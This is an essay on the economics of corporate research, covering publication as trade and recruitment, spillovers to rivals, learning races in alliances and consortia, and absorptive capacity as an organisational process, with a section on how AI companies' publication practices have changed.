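These benefits require different amounts of openness. A battery maker that only wants to understand outside work needs chemists who do research, but it could keep their results secret. If it wants to trade knowledge, outsiders have to know roughly what it has. If it wants to recruit scientists who care about publishing, it has to let them publish, even if outsiders tell it nothing.

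A consortium member's contract entitles it to the common laboratory's reports, so it doesn't have to do research or publish to get them. The argument therefore gives it a reason to do its own research only if it wants something from people outside the consortium, or if the consortium's scientists tell their best contacts things they leave out of the reports.

### Papers as an offer to trade

A published paper leaves out much of what the researchers learned. Suppose a battery maker publishes an electrolyte that survives 2,000 charging cycles. The paper gives the recipe, but not the dozen failed ways of drying the solvent or the experience needed to tell when a batch has gone wrong. A university group that wants this knowledge has to contact the firm, which can then ask for something in return.

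Hicks (1995) argues in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character* that companies publish because papers signal their tacit knowledge and build the technical reputation they need to barter with other research organisations. On this account, a firm publishes some of its knowledge so that it can trade the rest.

The best-known research on whether such links benefit firms is about drug companies. Cockburn and Henderson (1997), in *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, traced the history of 21 significant drugs and interviewed senior managers and scientists. They found that knowledge often moved in both directions between companies and publicly funded laboratories. Cockburn and Henderson (2001), in *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry*, give the example of vaccine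 development, in which researchers at Merck and in the public sector continually exchanged information.

They also measured firms' "connectedness", or working ties to outside researchers, by counting papers that company scientists wrote jointly with publicly funded ones. Better-connected firms got more important patents per research dollar. The published version, *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery* (1998), treats in-house basic research and incentives to publish as investments in absorptive capacity. It reports that connectedness was related to how firms organised their research. As drug discovery came to depend more on public science, the most productive companies began to reward their researchers for their standing among outside scientists.

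This is what one would expect if firms trade findings, but other explanations fit too. Good scientists attract co-authors and also find good drugs, so connectedness might only reflect which firms have good scientists. A joint paper also doesn't show that a trade took place, because new recruits often finish papers with their old supervisors. In that case the firm got its access by recruiting, and Cockburn and Henderson themselves say that hiring graduates gives companies access to the latest work in public laboratories. Lim (2000) treats R&D, connectedness, a science-oriented workplace and basic research as separate ways to build absorptive capacity, and finds that absorptive capacity varies by industry and scientific area. It makes sense to measure the four separately, because firms that have one often have the others.

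The drug industry is also an extreme case. Public research spending in its fields was almost as large as the companies' own, and Cockburn and Henderson think public research probably mattered more there than in any other industry except defence. A battery maker has fewer outside scientists worth exchanging findings with, although there may be plenty in electrolyte chemistry.

### What scientists will give up to publish

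Publishing could benefit a firm even if outsiders tell it nothing, because scientists may accept lower pay at a firm that lets them publish. A scientist's reputation depends on being the first to publish a discovery, so a scientist whose job forbids publishing loses credit with colleagues and perhaps the chance of a later university post.

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, looked for this effect in salaries by comparing different job offers to the same person. The effect is hard to find by comparing firms, because those that allow publishing may also hire better scientists, who earn more anywhere. Stern surveyed 107 biologists looking for permanent research jobs and used the answers of 66 who had received more than one research offer. Together, these 66 had received 166 offers.

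Across all the offers, salaries hardly differed between jobs that allowed publishing and jobs that didn't, but among offers to the same biologist, those that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. The gap was smaller and only marginally significant when Stern left out university jobs, which may appeal to scientists for other reasons. The result held up better when he measured incentives to publish. Outside universities, jobs with the strongest incentives paid about 20% less than those with the weakest.

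The 25% figure depends on very few jobs. Stern had the necessary salary data for 123 offers, and more than 90% of offers allowed publishing, so at most about a dozen forbade it. Those jobs may have paid more to make up for other drawbacks.

The result is also consistent with firms learning from taking part in science. If they do, they may pass part of the gain on to their scientists as higher pay, which would hide some of the discount scientists accept in order to publish. Lower pay at open firms means only that this discount is larger than any such bonus.

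Stern used the discount to question evidence from a 1994 study by Henderson and Cockburn, which found that drug companies with science-oriented practices were about 40% more productive per research dollar. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research, two thirds of it on scientists' pay. If its scientists accept 20% less, the same laboratory costs about $87 million, so the company can afford about 15% more research on its original budget. Lower pay would then account for over a third of the 40%, even if no knowledge came in from outside. Some of the rest may come from better scientists. In a preliminary check, Stern found that the biologists whom employers valued most were somewhat more likely to take jobs that allowed publishing.

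Cockburn and Henderson's result for connectedness may have the same problem, because it also uses patents per dollar. A firm whose scientists write papers with professors may get more patents per dollar partly because it pays its scientists less.

### Rivals read the papers too

A paper that impresses a professor also reaches the firm's competitors. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, separate research, which firms often publish, from the development of products, which they can protect more easily. In their model, research makes a firm's own inventions cheaper, but it may also make a rival's inventions cheaper. The firm should keep adding research until

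saving on its own inventions − profit lost to the rival's extra inventions = cost of the research

Suppose a study costs $1 million and saves a battery maker $1.5 million in development. The study is worth doing unless it would help a rival improve its batteries and take more than $500,000 of the firm's profit. Unlike the two-faces model, this model leaves out what the firm learns from others.

Arora and colleagues tested the idea on 3,807 American manufacturing firms between 1980 and 2015. They matched about 800,000 papers by the firms' scientists with 1.3 million patents. They treated a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the inventors had used the research. To check this, they compared the citations for some of the firms with answers to an earlier survey of laboratory directors. Directors at firms whose patents cited more corporate papers also tended to report that other firms'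 research had contributed more to their projects.

Among firms with at least one cited paper, the average firm's papers received 3.9 citations a year from its own patents and 8.6 from other companies' patents. Many of those other companies sold different things. When Arora and colleagues weighted each citation by how closely the two companies competed, the 8.6 fell to 3.1.

Firms published more if their own patents had cited their earlier papers, and less if rivals' patents had. The link with the firm's own patents held only for citations to recent papers and for citations from patents that were widely cited. Investors also valued a firm more highly, relative to its assets, when it used its own science, and less highly when rivals used it.

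In a promising field, a firm does more research and its rivals cite more of it, which can hide the harm from rivals. Arora and colleagues therefore used R&D tax credits, which vary between American states. A rival whose tax credit rises patents more, and so cites more papers, for reasons that have little to do with how promising the field is. With this method, one more citation by a typical rival was associated with the firm publishing about a fifth of a paper less per year, and one more citation by the firm's own patents with about a third of a paper more.

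A weakness of using tax credits is that they also help a rival make better products, which hurts the firm whether or not the rival reads its papers. This may partly explain why the estimated harm to a firm's market value became about eleven times as large when the study used tax credits. In other estimates that accounted for rivals' total R&D, the harm was smaller but remained. The study does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

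These results fit poorly with the idea that firms publish mainly to build a reputation, since any citation should help with that. But they don't directly test the idea of trade with universities. The citations come from companies' patents, while the benefit of trade would come from professors who read a paper and call its authors. A firm can lose when companies read its papers and still gain when professors do. Papers are also an imperfect measure of research, because a firm that publishes less may be doing just as much and keeping it secret.

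### The retreat from corporate science

Spending figures suggest that secrecy only partly explains why companies publish less. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that basic and applied research fell from 28% of American corporate R&D in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015, with development making up the rest. Publications by listed companies also fell in many industries, partly because established firms published less and partly because new firms did little research. Bell Labs employed about 15,000 people at its peak in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of whom had doctorates, and few companies have built a comparable lab since.

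Total corporate R&D grew a great deal, so a smaller share of it is not necessarily a smaller amount. American businesses still paid for about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, 43% of the national total.

One explanation for the decline is that rivals got better at using what firms published. Patents increasingly cited corporate science over the period, and citations by rivals grew faster than firms' citations of their own work. The published version of the patent study, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, suggests that firms will cut research's share of R&D as they become more sensitive to rivals' use of their research. The usual example is Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com built on many of its discoveries, while Xerox profited mainly from those close to its own business, such as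 the laser printer.

The other explanation is that large firms found a substitute in university start-ups. Between 1995 and 2015, the number of start-ups formed each year around American university inventions rose from under 200 to more than 900. A large firm could buy one of these companies or license its patents, which often required much less in-house science than starting from a journal article.

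If firms do research to gain access to outside science, as Rosenberg argues, they should have done more of it as universities produced more science. Instead, research shrank as a share of their R&D, which is a problem for his argument. One reply is that start-ups now interpret the science first, so their customers no longer need to do research to use it. That seems right, but it means that a firm's need for its own research depends on how outside knowledge reaches it. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, finds that university knowledge affects established firms' R&D only when it is embodied in inventions or in people with doctorates.

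The beginning of corporate research doesn't fit the argument very well either. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues point out in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that American companies built their laboratories when American universities were still behind the world frontier. The simpler explanation is that the companies did the research because nobody nearby was doing it for them, though they may have wanted access to European science, since most leading American scientists had trained in Europe.

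### Publication at AI companies

In the 2010s, artificial intelligence looked like an exception to this decline. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft published many of their main results, often within months. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in a paper that anyone could read.

Recruiting was an important reason for this openness. Most experts in the field came from universities and expected to keep publishing. After years of complaints that Apple's unusual secrecy made hiring harder, its head of AI research told a conference in December 2016 that its researchers could now publish. OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish when it started in 2015. A few weeks later, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term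 "for recruitment purposes", but that he expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. OpenAI released the email in 2024.

Publishing openly can also bring knowledge back to a firm without any private trade. Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, study this in AI by following the papers that cite a company's paper and examining how the knowledge in them returns to the company as knowledge it owns. For example, if a battery maker publishes a promising electrolyte, 20 university groups might try to improve it at their own expense, and the firm could patent products that use their improvements.

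But the transformer also shows that publishing can help competitors. OpenAI built its GPT models on the design and became one of Google's main rivals. OpenAI then became more secretive too, and in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 it left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power it needed, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

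If an AI lab delays a paper, another team can easily publish the same idea within six months and take the credit. One former DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish was a career killer. Stern's results would lead us to expect such a complaint, but a single complaint is weak evidence of how many scientists leave or turn down jobs.

Some competitors did publish. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training methods for a leading reasoning model in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer the year before that the company lost little by publishing and that it helped to attract talent. A company trying to catch up has less to lose from being copied than the leader does, and it needs a reputation more.

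The timing of the retreat fits the trade-off in Arora and colleagues' model. The large companies became more secretive once rivals could quickly turn a paper into a competing product. The effect of secrecy on hiring is much less clear. Pay for top AI researchers rose enormously in the same years, which could reflect compensation for not publishing, but the companies were also competing fiercely for a small number of people. To separate these explanations, someone would have to repeat Stern's comparison with AI researchers who had offers from both open and secretive companies. Companies may have less reason to keep safety findings secret, since a rival that uses them does not necessarily take any customers.

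The effect on exchange is also hard for outsiders to observe. Researchers at rival AI companies often know each other from graduate school and change employers frequently, so much knowledge can spread without being published. Secretive AI companies may therefore lose less contact with outside science than a secretive drug company would.

### Whether secret research would be enough

Of the three benefits, recruitment is the best supported. Stern compared job offers made to the same person, and people who ran AI companies said openly that they published to attract staff. The evidence that firms trade findings is weaker, because joint papers could instead mean that a firm has better or cheaper scientists.

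But recruitment is a better explanation of why firms publish than of why they do research. A battery maker with no use for chemists would not hire them just because they were 25% cheaper. It needs another reason to have a laboratory, and the discount makes that laboratory cheaper to run. For a consortium member, the reason could be the need to understand the common laboratory's results, which secret research would also meet.

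Secrecy costs a firm money in higher pay. Suppose two thirds of the battery maker's $15 million goes on its chemists' pay, and that they would accept 25% less for the right to publish. If they can publish now, a ban would raise their pay from $10 million to about $13.3 million. The firm should ban publication only if its papers cost it more than $3.3 million a year in business lost to rivals, or somewhat more if a ban would also make outside scientists stop calling. Closing the laboratory would end those calls too, so a firm that is locked out could lose its contacts as well as its knowledge.

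A firm can publish some of its research and keep the rest secret. A battery maker could let its chemists publish on why electrolytes decay, where universities have the most to offer in return, and keep quiet about additives and coating methods that a rival could copy in a month. It could also leave some of the publishing to the consortium. If the common laboratory published under its own name, outside scientists would have a reason to talk to its staff, and the members could share the cost of the research and publishing. But the members would hear from those scientists only through the laboratory, unless they sent some of their own chemists to work there and co-author the papers.

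## The case that partners keep research in order to out-learn each other

A contract can oblige two firms to share what they know, but it can't make them learn at the same speed. Suppose a battery maker that is good at chemistry forms an alliance with one that is good at manufacturing. The chemistry firm learns its partner's manufacturing skills in two years, while the manufacturer needs four years to learn the chemistry. For the next two years, the chemistry firm can manage alone and its partner can't, so the chemistry firm can demand better terms or leave. On the view that an alliance is a race to learn, firms keep their own researchers to avoid being the slower partner.

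### Intent, transparency and receptivity

The view owes most to Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and inter-partner learning within international strategic alliances*, a study of nine alliances. Hamel argues that three things determine how much a firm learns from its partner:

- **Intent** is whether the firm goes into the alliance to learn its partner's skills, or only to make use of them.
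- **Transparency** is how much the partner lets the firm see, deliberately or not.
- **Receptivity** is how able and willing the firm's own people are to learn.

Receptivity is close to absorptive capacity as Cohen and Levinthal describe it. Intent and transparency explain why a firm with excellent chemists might still learn nothing. Its managers may only want cheap cells, or its partner may keep visitors out of the factory.

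Hamel concluded from interviews with both partners in one alliance that the European firm had gained bargaining power over its Japanese partner as it learned, and that each completed stage of learning opened the way to the next. Managers at another Japanese firm, whose European partner was similarly eager to learn, thought that control ultimately came from being ahead in creating the next generation of skills. This gives firms a second reason to keep a laboratory, because a firm that keeps discovering things has something its partner hasn't learned yet.

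Another of Hamel's interviewees, an executive at an American industrial company, described a 20-year alliance with a Japanese firm that had "learned the business from us" and now competed with the American company outside Japan.

These are managers' accounts of nine alliances, and a manager whose company has fallen behind may prefer to blame a scheming partner. Hamel also generalized about whole countries, suggesting that Japanese firms learned well from partners and that American and British firms were too arrogant to do so. Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996), in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, call these "extraordinarily broad generalizations from minimal evidence". In their patent data, Japanese firms learned no more from their partners than other firms did.

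### When a partner leaves

Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, try to work out when partners will race to learn from each other. They distinguish private benefits from common benefits. A firm earns private benefits on its own, by using what it learned from its partner in business outside the alliance. Common benefits come from the alliance's business, where the partners together apply what both have learned. Competition between partners is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large relative to its common ones. The balance depends on what they call relative scope, roughly how much of the firm's business the alliance covers. A firm with most of its business outside the alliance has many other uses for what it learns.

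Suppose the alliance costs each of the two battery makers $3 million a year, and the common benefits arrive only when both have finished learning. After two years the chemistry firm has learned what it wanted, and it keeps its private benefits whether or not it stays. It should stay only if its share of the common benefits is worth more than what it would pay while waiting for the other firm to finish.

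| Years the slower partner still needs | Cost of waiting | Common benefit of $10 million | Common benefit of $5 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3 million | Stays | Stays |
| 2 | $6 million | Stays | Leaves |
| 4 | $12 million | Leaves | Leaves |

Once a firm has gained its private benefits, their size doesn't affect whether it stays in the alliance. They matter when it decides whether to join, because they can draw it into an alliance even if it cares little about the common benefits. As Kapmeier points out in *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances*, a firm that wants only private benefits will leave as soon as it has learned enough.

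The slower partner can use in-house research to keep the faster one from leaving. Suppose the common benefit is worth $5 million to each partner, and the manufacturer also expects $8 million in private benefits from learning the chemistry. Without its own chemists, the manufacturer needs two more years, so its partner leaves and it gets nothing. If a laboratory cut this to one year, the partner would wait. The manufacturer would then pay $3 million for another year of the alliance and receive $13 million, so the laboratory would be worth up to $10 million to it. Cohen and Levinthal's argument is mainly about whether a firm can learn something at all, whereas this manufacturer could learn the chemistry without a laboratory, but not before its partner left.

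Partners may withdraw from an alliance before any of them has finished learning. Kapmeier retells the case of an Indian firm that pulled a considerable part of its resources out of an alliance with an American firm. The American firm withdrew a similar amount, and the alliance ended shortly afterwards. Inkpen and Beamish, in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, argue more generally that shifts in bargaining power make such ventures unstable.

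*A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) objects that Khanna and colleagues rely on simple economic models that are somewhat disconnected from how people manage alliances. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (2000), in *The economic modeling of strategy process*, reply that clean models and close observation of firms complement each other. That seems right, but it is harder to explain why a firm that is likely to lose a learning race would take part. A manufacturer that could foresee its partner leaving after two years would not have joined. Inkpen later called the idea of a learning race "largely unrealistic" for this reason.

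### Why the stronger partner might hold back

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, build a model around that objection. Two firms each decide whether to share what they know. If both share, their joint project is worth V, and the sharing costs them I in total, split equally. Sharing also gives each firm an outside option, which is what it could earn from its new knowledge if it left before the project was finished. The firms bargain over V, and each ends up with

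payoff = own outside option + ½ · (V − both outside options) − ½ · I

Neither firm gains by sharing if the other doesn't, and neither can sue the other for sharing badly. So they share only if both payoffs are at least zero, which requires V − I to be at least the gap between the two outside options.

Suppose V is 20, I is 8 and the weaker partner's outside option is 2.

| Stronger partner's outside option | Payoffs if both share: stronger / weaker | Do they share? |
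| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8 / 4 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 / 2 | Yes |
| 14 | 12 / 0 | Just |
| 16 | 13 / −1 | No, so both get 0 |

The stronger partner gains from being a better learner until its outside option reaches 14. Beyond that, the weaker partner refuses to share and both lose. A firm that would otherwise learn too well should therefore limit its own absorptive capacity, and the limit should be visible to its partner and hard to reverse. The weaker partner has no reason to hold back, and in the model it always learns as much as it can.

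The fear behind the model does occur in practice. Nypro, a maker of plastic parts, worked with a division of Johnson & Johnson on moulds for disposable contact lenses. Senior managers at Nypro opposed merging the two engineering teams more fully, partly because they feared their partner might use Nypro's trade secrets to develop another way of making lenses. Arora and colleagues also give examples of restraint. Toyota separated the consultants who help its suppliers from its purchasing department, so that suppliers could accept help without expecting Toyota to demand lower prices. Cisco's head of alliances recommended internal firewalls around partners' confidential information.

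But neither company reduced its own ability to do research. Toyota's engineers could understand a supplier's factory as well as before, and the separation only limited who else learned what they found. So even if strong partners do hold back, as the model predicts, they may do it with firewalls and keep their own laboratories.

### Learning from one partner in particular

In the models so far, a firm is simply a fast or a slow learner. Lane and Lubatkin (1998), in *Relative Absorptive-Capacity and Interorganizational Learning*, point out that the usual definition of absorptive capacity implies a firm can learn equally well from any other firm. They propose "relative absorptive capacity", a firm's ability to learn from a particular partner, which depends on how similar the two firms are in three respects.

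To learn from its partner, a firm needs the same general background knowledge, though not the same specialities, since two firms that know exactly the same things have nothing to teach each other. How the firms are organised also matters, including how they pay people and who makes decisions about research. Finally, the learner needs to be familiar with its partner's problems. A chemist who has only worked on phone batteries may not see why a maker of car batteries cares so much about what happens at −20°C, and so may miss the point of much of its research.

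Lane and Lubatkin tested this on alliances between drug companies and biotechnology firms. Firms learned more from partners that had similar basic knowledge and belonged to the same research communities. They also learned more when both firms were alike in how they paid staff, how far they centralised research and how strictly formal rules governed lower managers. These measures explained differences in learning better than R&D spending did. A 2010 review by Volberda, Foss and Lyles, quoted in the blog post *Relative absorptive capacity*, concludes that R&D is less relevant than similarity when knowledge passes between firms.

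That conclusion needs care because large drug companies all do a great deal of research, and comparing them can't show what would happen to one that closed its laboratories. A firm also usually gets its basic knowledge, and its place in a research community, by doing research. The result is better evidence about which research helps a firm learn than about whether it needs any. If the consortium works on liquid electrolytes, for example, a battery maker may learn more with $5 million of liquid-electrolyte research than with $15 million of ceramics research.

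The findings on organisation are harder to reconcile with the idea that members must pay for research twice, because changing how a firm pays its chemists, or who approves their projects, may cost much less than a larger laboratory. But such changes can help only so much in a consortium, because a shared laboratory that serves four different firms can hardly be organised like all of them.

### What patent citations show

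Mowery and colleagues used patent citations to measure how much firms learned from their alliance partners. Each American patent lists the earlier patents on which it builds. If the share of a firm's citations that go to its partner's patents rises from 2% before an alliance to 5% afterwards, they count the increase of three percentage points as learning.

They compared 792 alliances formed in 1985 and 1986, each with at least one American partner, with 858 random pairs of unallied firms. On average, allied firms' citations of each other rose no more than those of the random pairs. But the changes were larger among allied firms, because some partners were becoming more alike and others less so. For two American firms in different industries, the estimates imply a typical change, up or down, of about 1.0 percentage point with an alliance and 0.4 without one.

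Mowery and colleagues then looked only at the 191 alliances in which the partners cited each other more afterwards. Firms that had already cited their partner's patents before the alliance learned more from it, which supports Lane and Lubatkin's emphasis on overlap. Partners in the same line of business learned less from each other, as expected if competitors hide what they know. R&D intensity had no detectable effect on how much firms learned.

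This last result appears to count against the race view, since a firm that spends heavily on research should learn faster. But the test was weak. It had R&D and sales figures for only 155 cases, and the figures covered each company's whole business, not just the field of the alliance. It also left out the alliances where citations had not risen, where firms that did too little research to learn anything would most likely be found.

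Mowery and colleagues may also miss differences in how fast firms learned. They compared patents from before 1985 with all those that firms applied for from 1987 and received by late 1994, so a firm that learned everything in two years could look the same as one that took six. Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, instead followed citations over the life of alliances and found that learning rises and then falls. Technological similarity helped only modestly at the beginning, but moderate similarity helped a great deal later on. Having a wide range of technologies raised learning early and mattered less later.

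An earlier version of the work, *The Timing of Knowledge Flows in Interorganizational Relationships* (2006), reports that R&D spending influenced both how much knowledge flowed between firms and when. It concludes that the ability to learn quickly is an important part of absorptive capacity that others had overlooked. This supports the race view better, since that view depends on research affecting when firms learn, not only how much.

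*Strategic alliances and knowledge* (2014) finds a similar pattern, with learning increasing and then decreasing over an alliance's duration. The rise and fall alone doesn't show that partners are racing to out-learn each other. A partner may stop learning because it has learned what it wanted and is about to leave, or because the other firm has nothing more to teach.

Patent citations are also a poor measure of learning. They record knowledge that someone has written down, while the skills partners most want are often tacit. Mowery and colleagues assume that firms acquire the two kinds of knowledge together. That may be true for electrolytes, but a battery maker that learned to run its partner's coating line might never patent anything as a result. Citations can also rise without any learning from the partner. The patent examiner decides which earlier patents a patent lists, and an alliance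 may move a firm into its partner's field, where it would have to cite the partner's patents anyway.

### Using a skill without learning it

Many firms may not be trying to out-learn their partners. Hamel distinguished between gaining access to a partner's skills and acquiring them, and Mowery and colleagues use the distinction to explain why some partners' skills diverge. If one firm designs an advanced chip and another manufactures it, the designer needs to know what the factory can make, but not how to make it. Each can then concentrate on what it does best, and their patents become less alike.

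For these firms, an alliance is a reason to do less research in the partner's field. The chemistry firm could stop working on manufacturing and spend the money on electrolytes. It would then depend on its partner, so the arrangement works best when the partner has little to gain by leaving. Arora and colleagues, citing several studies, say that only a few firms appear to aim to out-learn their partners, though learning is an important goal in many alliances.

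### A race among many members

A consortium with a common laboratory also works differently. The four battery makers learn mostly from a laboratory that sells no batteries, so it has no customers to lose to a member that learns its secrets. A member's threat to leave is also weaker than in an alliance of two, because the laboratory would still have $30 million of its $40 million budget.

Members can race to be the first to use the results. *The Scope of Alliances* defines private benefits, for alliances of any size, as those that go to only some of the participants, and a head start is one example. Suppose an extra $5 million of in-house research would get a battery maker to market six months before the other three members and take $8 million of profit from them. It should spend the money, but so should the others, since a member that held back alone would lose $8 million. If all four spend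 it, nobody gets a head start and each is $5 million worse off.

A race of this kind could explain why members spend more on research than understanding the reports requires. Members that sell nothing in competition with the others offer a way to check. They need to understand the results as much as the others do, but they have no rivals in the consortium to out-learn. If they kept laboratories as large as everyone else's, the race would be a poor explanation.

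As a consortium gains members, free-riding may become a bigger worry than racing. Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010) note that both can arise when the benefits of an alliance are available to every partner. Trouble of this sort arose at SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers. Its founders wanted members to work together on manufacturing processes, but expertise in those processes was central to how members competed, and the leading firms risked helping members who had little to offer in return. Members were reluctant to share, and SEMATECH turned from developing its own complete process towards spreading knowledge and transferring technology.

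Rivalry can therefore lead members to leave the most valuable questions out of a consortium, so they have to answer those questions in their own laboratories. This does not explain why they also do their own research on questions the consortium covers.

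## The case that absorption is an organisational process and not an R&D budget

A battery maker could learn faster than all its partners and still gain nothing if what its chemists learned never reached a factory. Cohen and Levinthal knew this, but their main test used R&D spending, and most later researchers also used R&D figures. Many management scholars think relying on these figures was a mistake, because two firms with the same research budget can differ greatly in how much outside knowledge they use.

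### Understanding research and using it

Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension*, divide absorption into four steps:

1. **Acquire:** the firm finds and obtains outside knowledge that matters to its business.
2. **Assimilate:** its staff analyse the knowledge and come to understand it.
3. **Transform:** they combine it with what the firm already knows, which may mean dropping old ideas or seeing familiar facts differently.
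4. **Exploit:** the firm builds the result into its products and operations.

Zahra and George divide absorptive capacity into potential capacity, the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, and realised capacity, the ability to transform and exploit it. They call the ratio of realised to potential capacity the efficiency factor. They expect it to be higher where people in different parts of a firm share knowledge easily, whether through friendships or formal coordinators.

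They give no units for the two capacities, but counting findings shows how the ratio works. Suppose the common laboratory sends its members 40 findings a year, and two members differ as follows.

| | Member with a $15 million laboratory | Member with a $7 million laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings it understands | 30 | 15 |
| Findings it uses | 3 | 9 |
| Efficiency factor | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The larger laboratory has excellent chemists, but they work in a different city from the factories. Plant managers earn bonuses for output, so a trial that stops the production line costs them money. Of the 27 findings that the firm understands but doesn't use, 15 need a trial that no plant manager will approve. Another 8 are about solid electrolytes, which no product division considers its business. The last 4 don't suit the firm's batteries.

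If this firm hired enough chemists to understand 36 findings, it would use only three or four of them, given the share of understood findings it currently uses. Paying plant managers to run trials would probably cost much less, and if the firm then used 7 of the 15 blocked findings, it would use 10 in total.

Intel seems to have had a milder version of this problem. *The Configuration of Internal and External Practiced Routines of Absorptive Capacity* (Lewin, Massini and Peeters, 2008) cites research by Robert Burgelman, who found that people at the company shared an unwritten sense of what belonged to the personal computer business. Projects outside that boundary did not get funding. An engineer there could have understood an outside discovery and still had no way to use it.

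Intel may have been right to concentrate on what it did best, so a low efficiency factor is not always a fault. The battery maker also gained by understanding the four findings that didn't suit it, because it avoided wasting money on them, but the ratio counts them as losses. A firm that understands only two findings and uses both gets a perfect score. The ratio is therefore more useful for finding where a firm loses knowledge than for ranking firms.

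There is some evidence that understanding knowledge and using it are separate abilities. A 2001 study by Lane, Salk and Lyles, described in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity* (Volberda, Foss and Lyles, 2009), measured them separately. Recognising and assimilating knowledge affected how much a firm learned, while the ability to use it was directly linked to the firm's performance. Different practices may also build the two abilities. In 2005, Jansen, Van den Bosch and Volberda found that in the units of one large company, job rotation and cross-departmental teams went with higher potential capacity (understanding knowledge). Close ties among staff and shared norms went with higher realised capacity (using it).

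### Recognition and power

Todorova and Durisin replied to Zahra and George in 2007, in *Absorptive Capacity: Valuing a Reconceptualization*. One of their objections was that the four steps leave out recognising the value of outside knowledge, which came first in Cohen and Levinthal's definition. This step matters because a firm won't try to acquire knowledge it considers worthless.

Consortium members receive every report under their contract, so acquiring the findings takes no skill. It is harder to recognise which of the 40 reports deserve a chemist's time. A firm without enough prior knowledge of the field can read all of them and still miss the important ones.

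They also disagreed about transformation. As Volberda and colleagues summarise the argument, a firm either assimilates new knowledge or transforms it, depending on how well the knowledge fits the way its people already think. An additive that makes a liquid electrolyte last longer fits what the battery maker's chemists believe, so they can assimilate it and use it. A solid electrolyte that makes half the parts of the cell unnecessary does not fit, so the chemists have to change their idea of what a battery is in order to understand it.

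This is a serious problem for the efficiency factor, because Zahra and George count transformation as part of using knowledge, while in the second case transformation is part of understanding it. If the chemists fail to understand the solid electrolyte, it isn't clear whether the firm lacks potential or realised capacity. The count of findings understood and used still works, because it depends only on what the chemists can explain and what the factory does.

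Todorova and Durisin also gave power a larger role. Suppose the liquid-battery division earns 90% of the firm's profit, and its head sits on the committee that funds new products. A solid battery would take customers from that division. The head may vote against funding it however well the chemists explain the technology, and hiring more chemists won't change the vote.

From outside, a committee that rejects solid electrolytes to protect its own division is easy to mistake for one that doesn't understand them. One way to tell the difference is to see whether better information changes the decision. A committee that doesn't understand the technology might fund it after a good demonstration, but one protecting its division would probably ask for another study.

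Rules for allocating money can also favour new technology. In the 1980s Intel allocated resources each year partly according to changes in the profit margins of its businesses. Lewin and colleagues say this rule partly explains how Intel went from making memory chips to making microprocessors. The rule moved money and staff to the more profitable business without anyone having to win an argument about the company's future.

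### How a concept turned into a budget

While some scholars argued about the steps, many others used absorptive capacity without asking what it consisted of. Lane, Koka and Pathak argued in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity* (2006) that researchers had reified the concept, treating an abstract idea as if it were a concrete thing. In practice, researchers usually equated it with R&D spending.

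Lane and his colleagues examined 289 papers from 14 journals. According to Lewin and colleagues, these were the journals that published, between July 1991 and June 2002, at least five papers citing Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 article. Lane and his colleagues judged only six of the 289 papers central to research on absorptive capacity. Four of the six were about knowledge passing between firms, including Lane's own paper with Lubatkin on relative absorptive capacity.

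Lane and colleagues complained mainly that few researchers had tried to revise the definition, few had studied the processes by which firms absorb knowledge, and almost all had measured absorptive capacity only in connection with R&D. They also concluded that five assumptions lay behind most of the research and had held it back.

The count of six is less damning than it sounds, because scholars often cite a famous article in passing and a paper on joint ventures need not test every idea it mentions. The complaint about measurement is more serious. Suppose a study finds that firms with larger research budgets get more patents, and concludes that absorptive capacity helps firms innovate. A laboratory would produce patents even if its chemists never read an outside paper, so the study would have found the same result if absorptive capacity did not exist.

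Researchers used R&D figures largely because companies publish them, whereas companies don't publish how often a chemist persuades a plant manager to run a trial. Mowery and colleagues, who used R&D intensity in their own study of alliances, said that R&D intensity measures what a firm puts into building capabilities and is a poor guide to whether those capabilities change.

More R&D spending may not go with better results. Van den Bosch, Van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity: Antecedents, Models and Outcomes*, report a study of computer modem makers by Stock and colleagues. Firms with higher R&D intensity did better at developing new products up to a point, after which they did worse. Some of the firms with the highest intensity may have been in trouble, with sales that had fallen faster than their research budgets.

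### Routines and people

Lewin and colleagues tried to fix the concept of absorptive capacity by describing the routines, or regular practices, that firms use to absorb knowledge. External routines bring in knowledge from customers, partners and rivals. A company might, for example, search competitors' patent applications or have gatekeepers who follow outside work. Firms use internal routines to encourage new ideas, choose which ones to fund, and spread good practices internally. They use another set to compare their own rate of change with that of the world outside.

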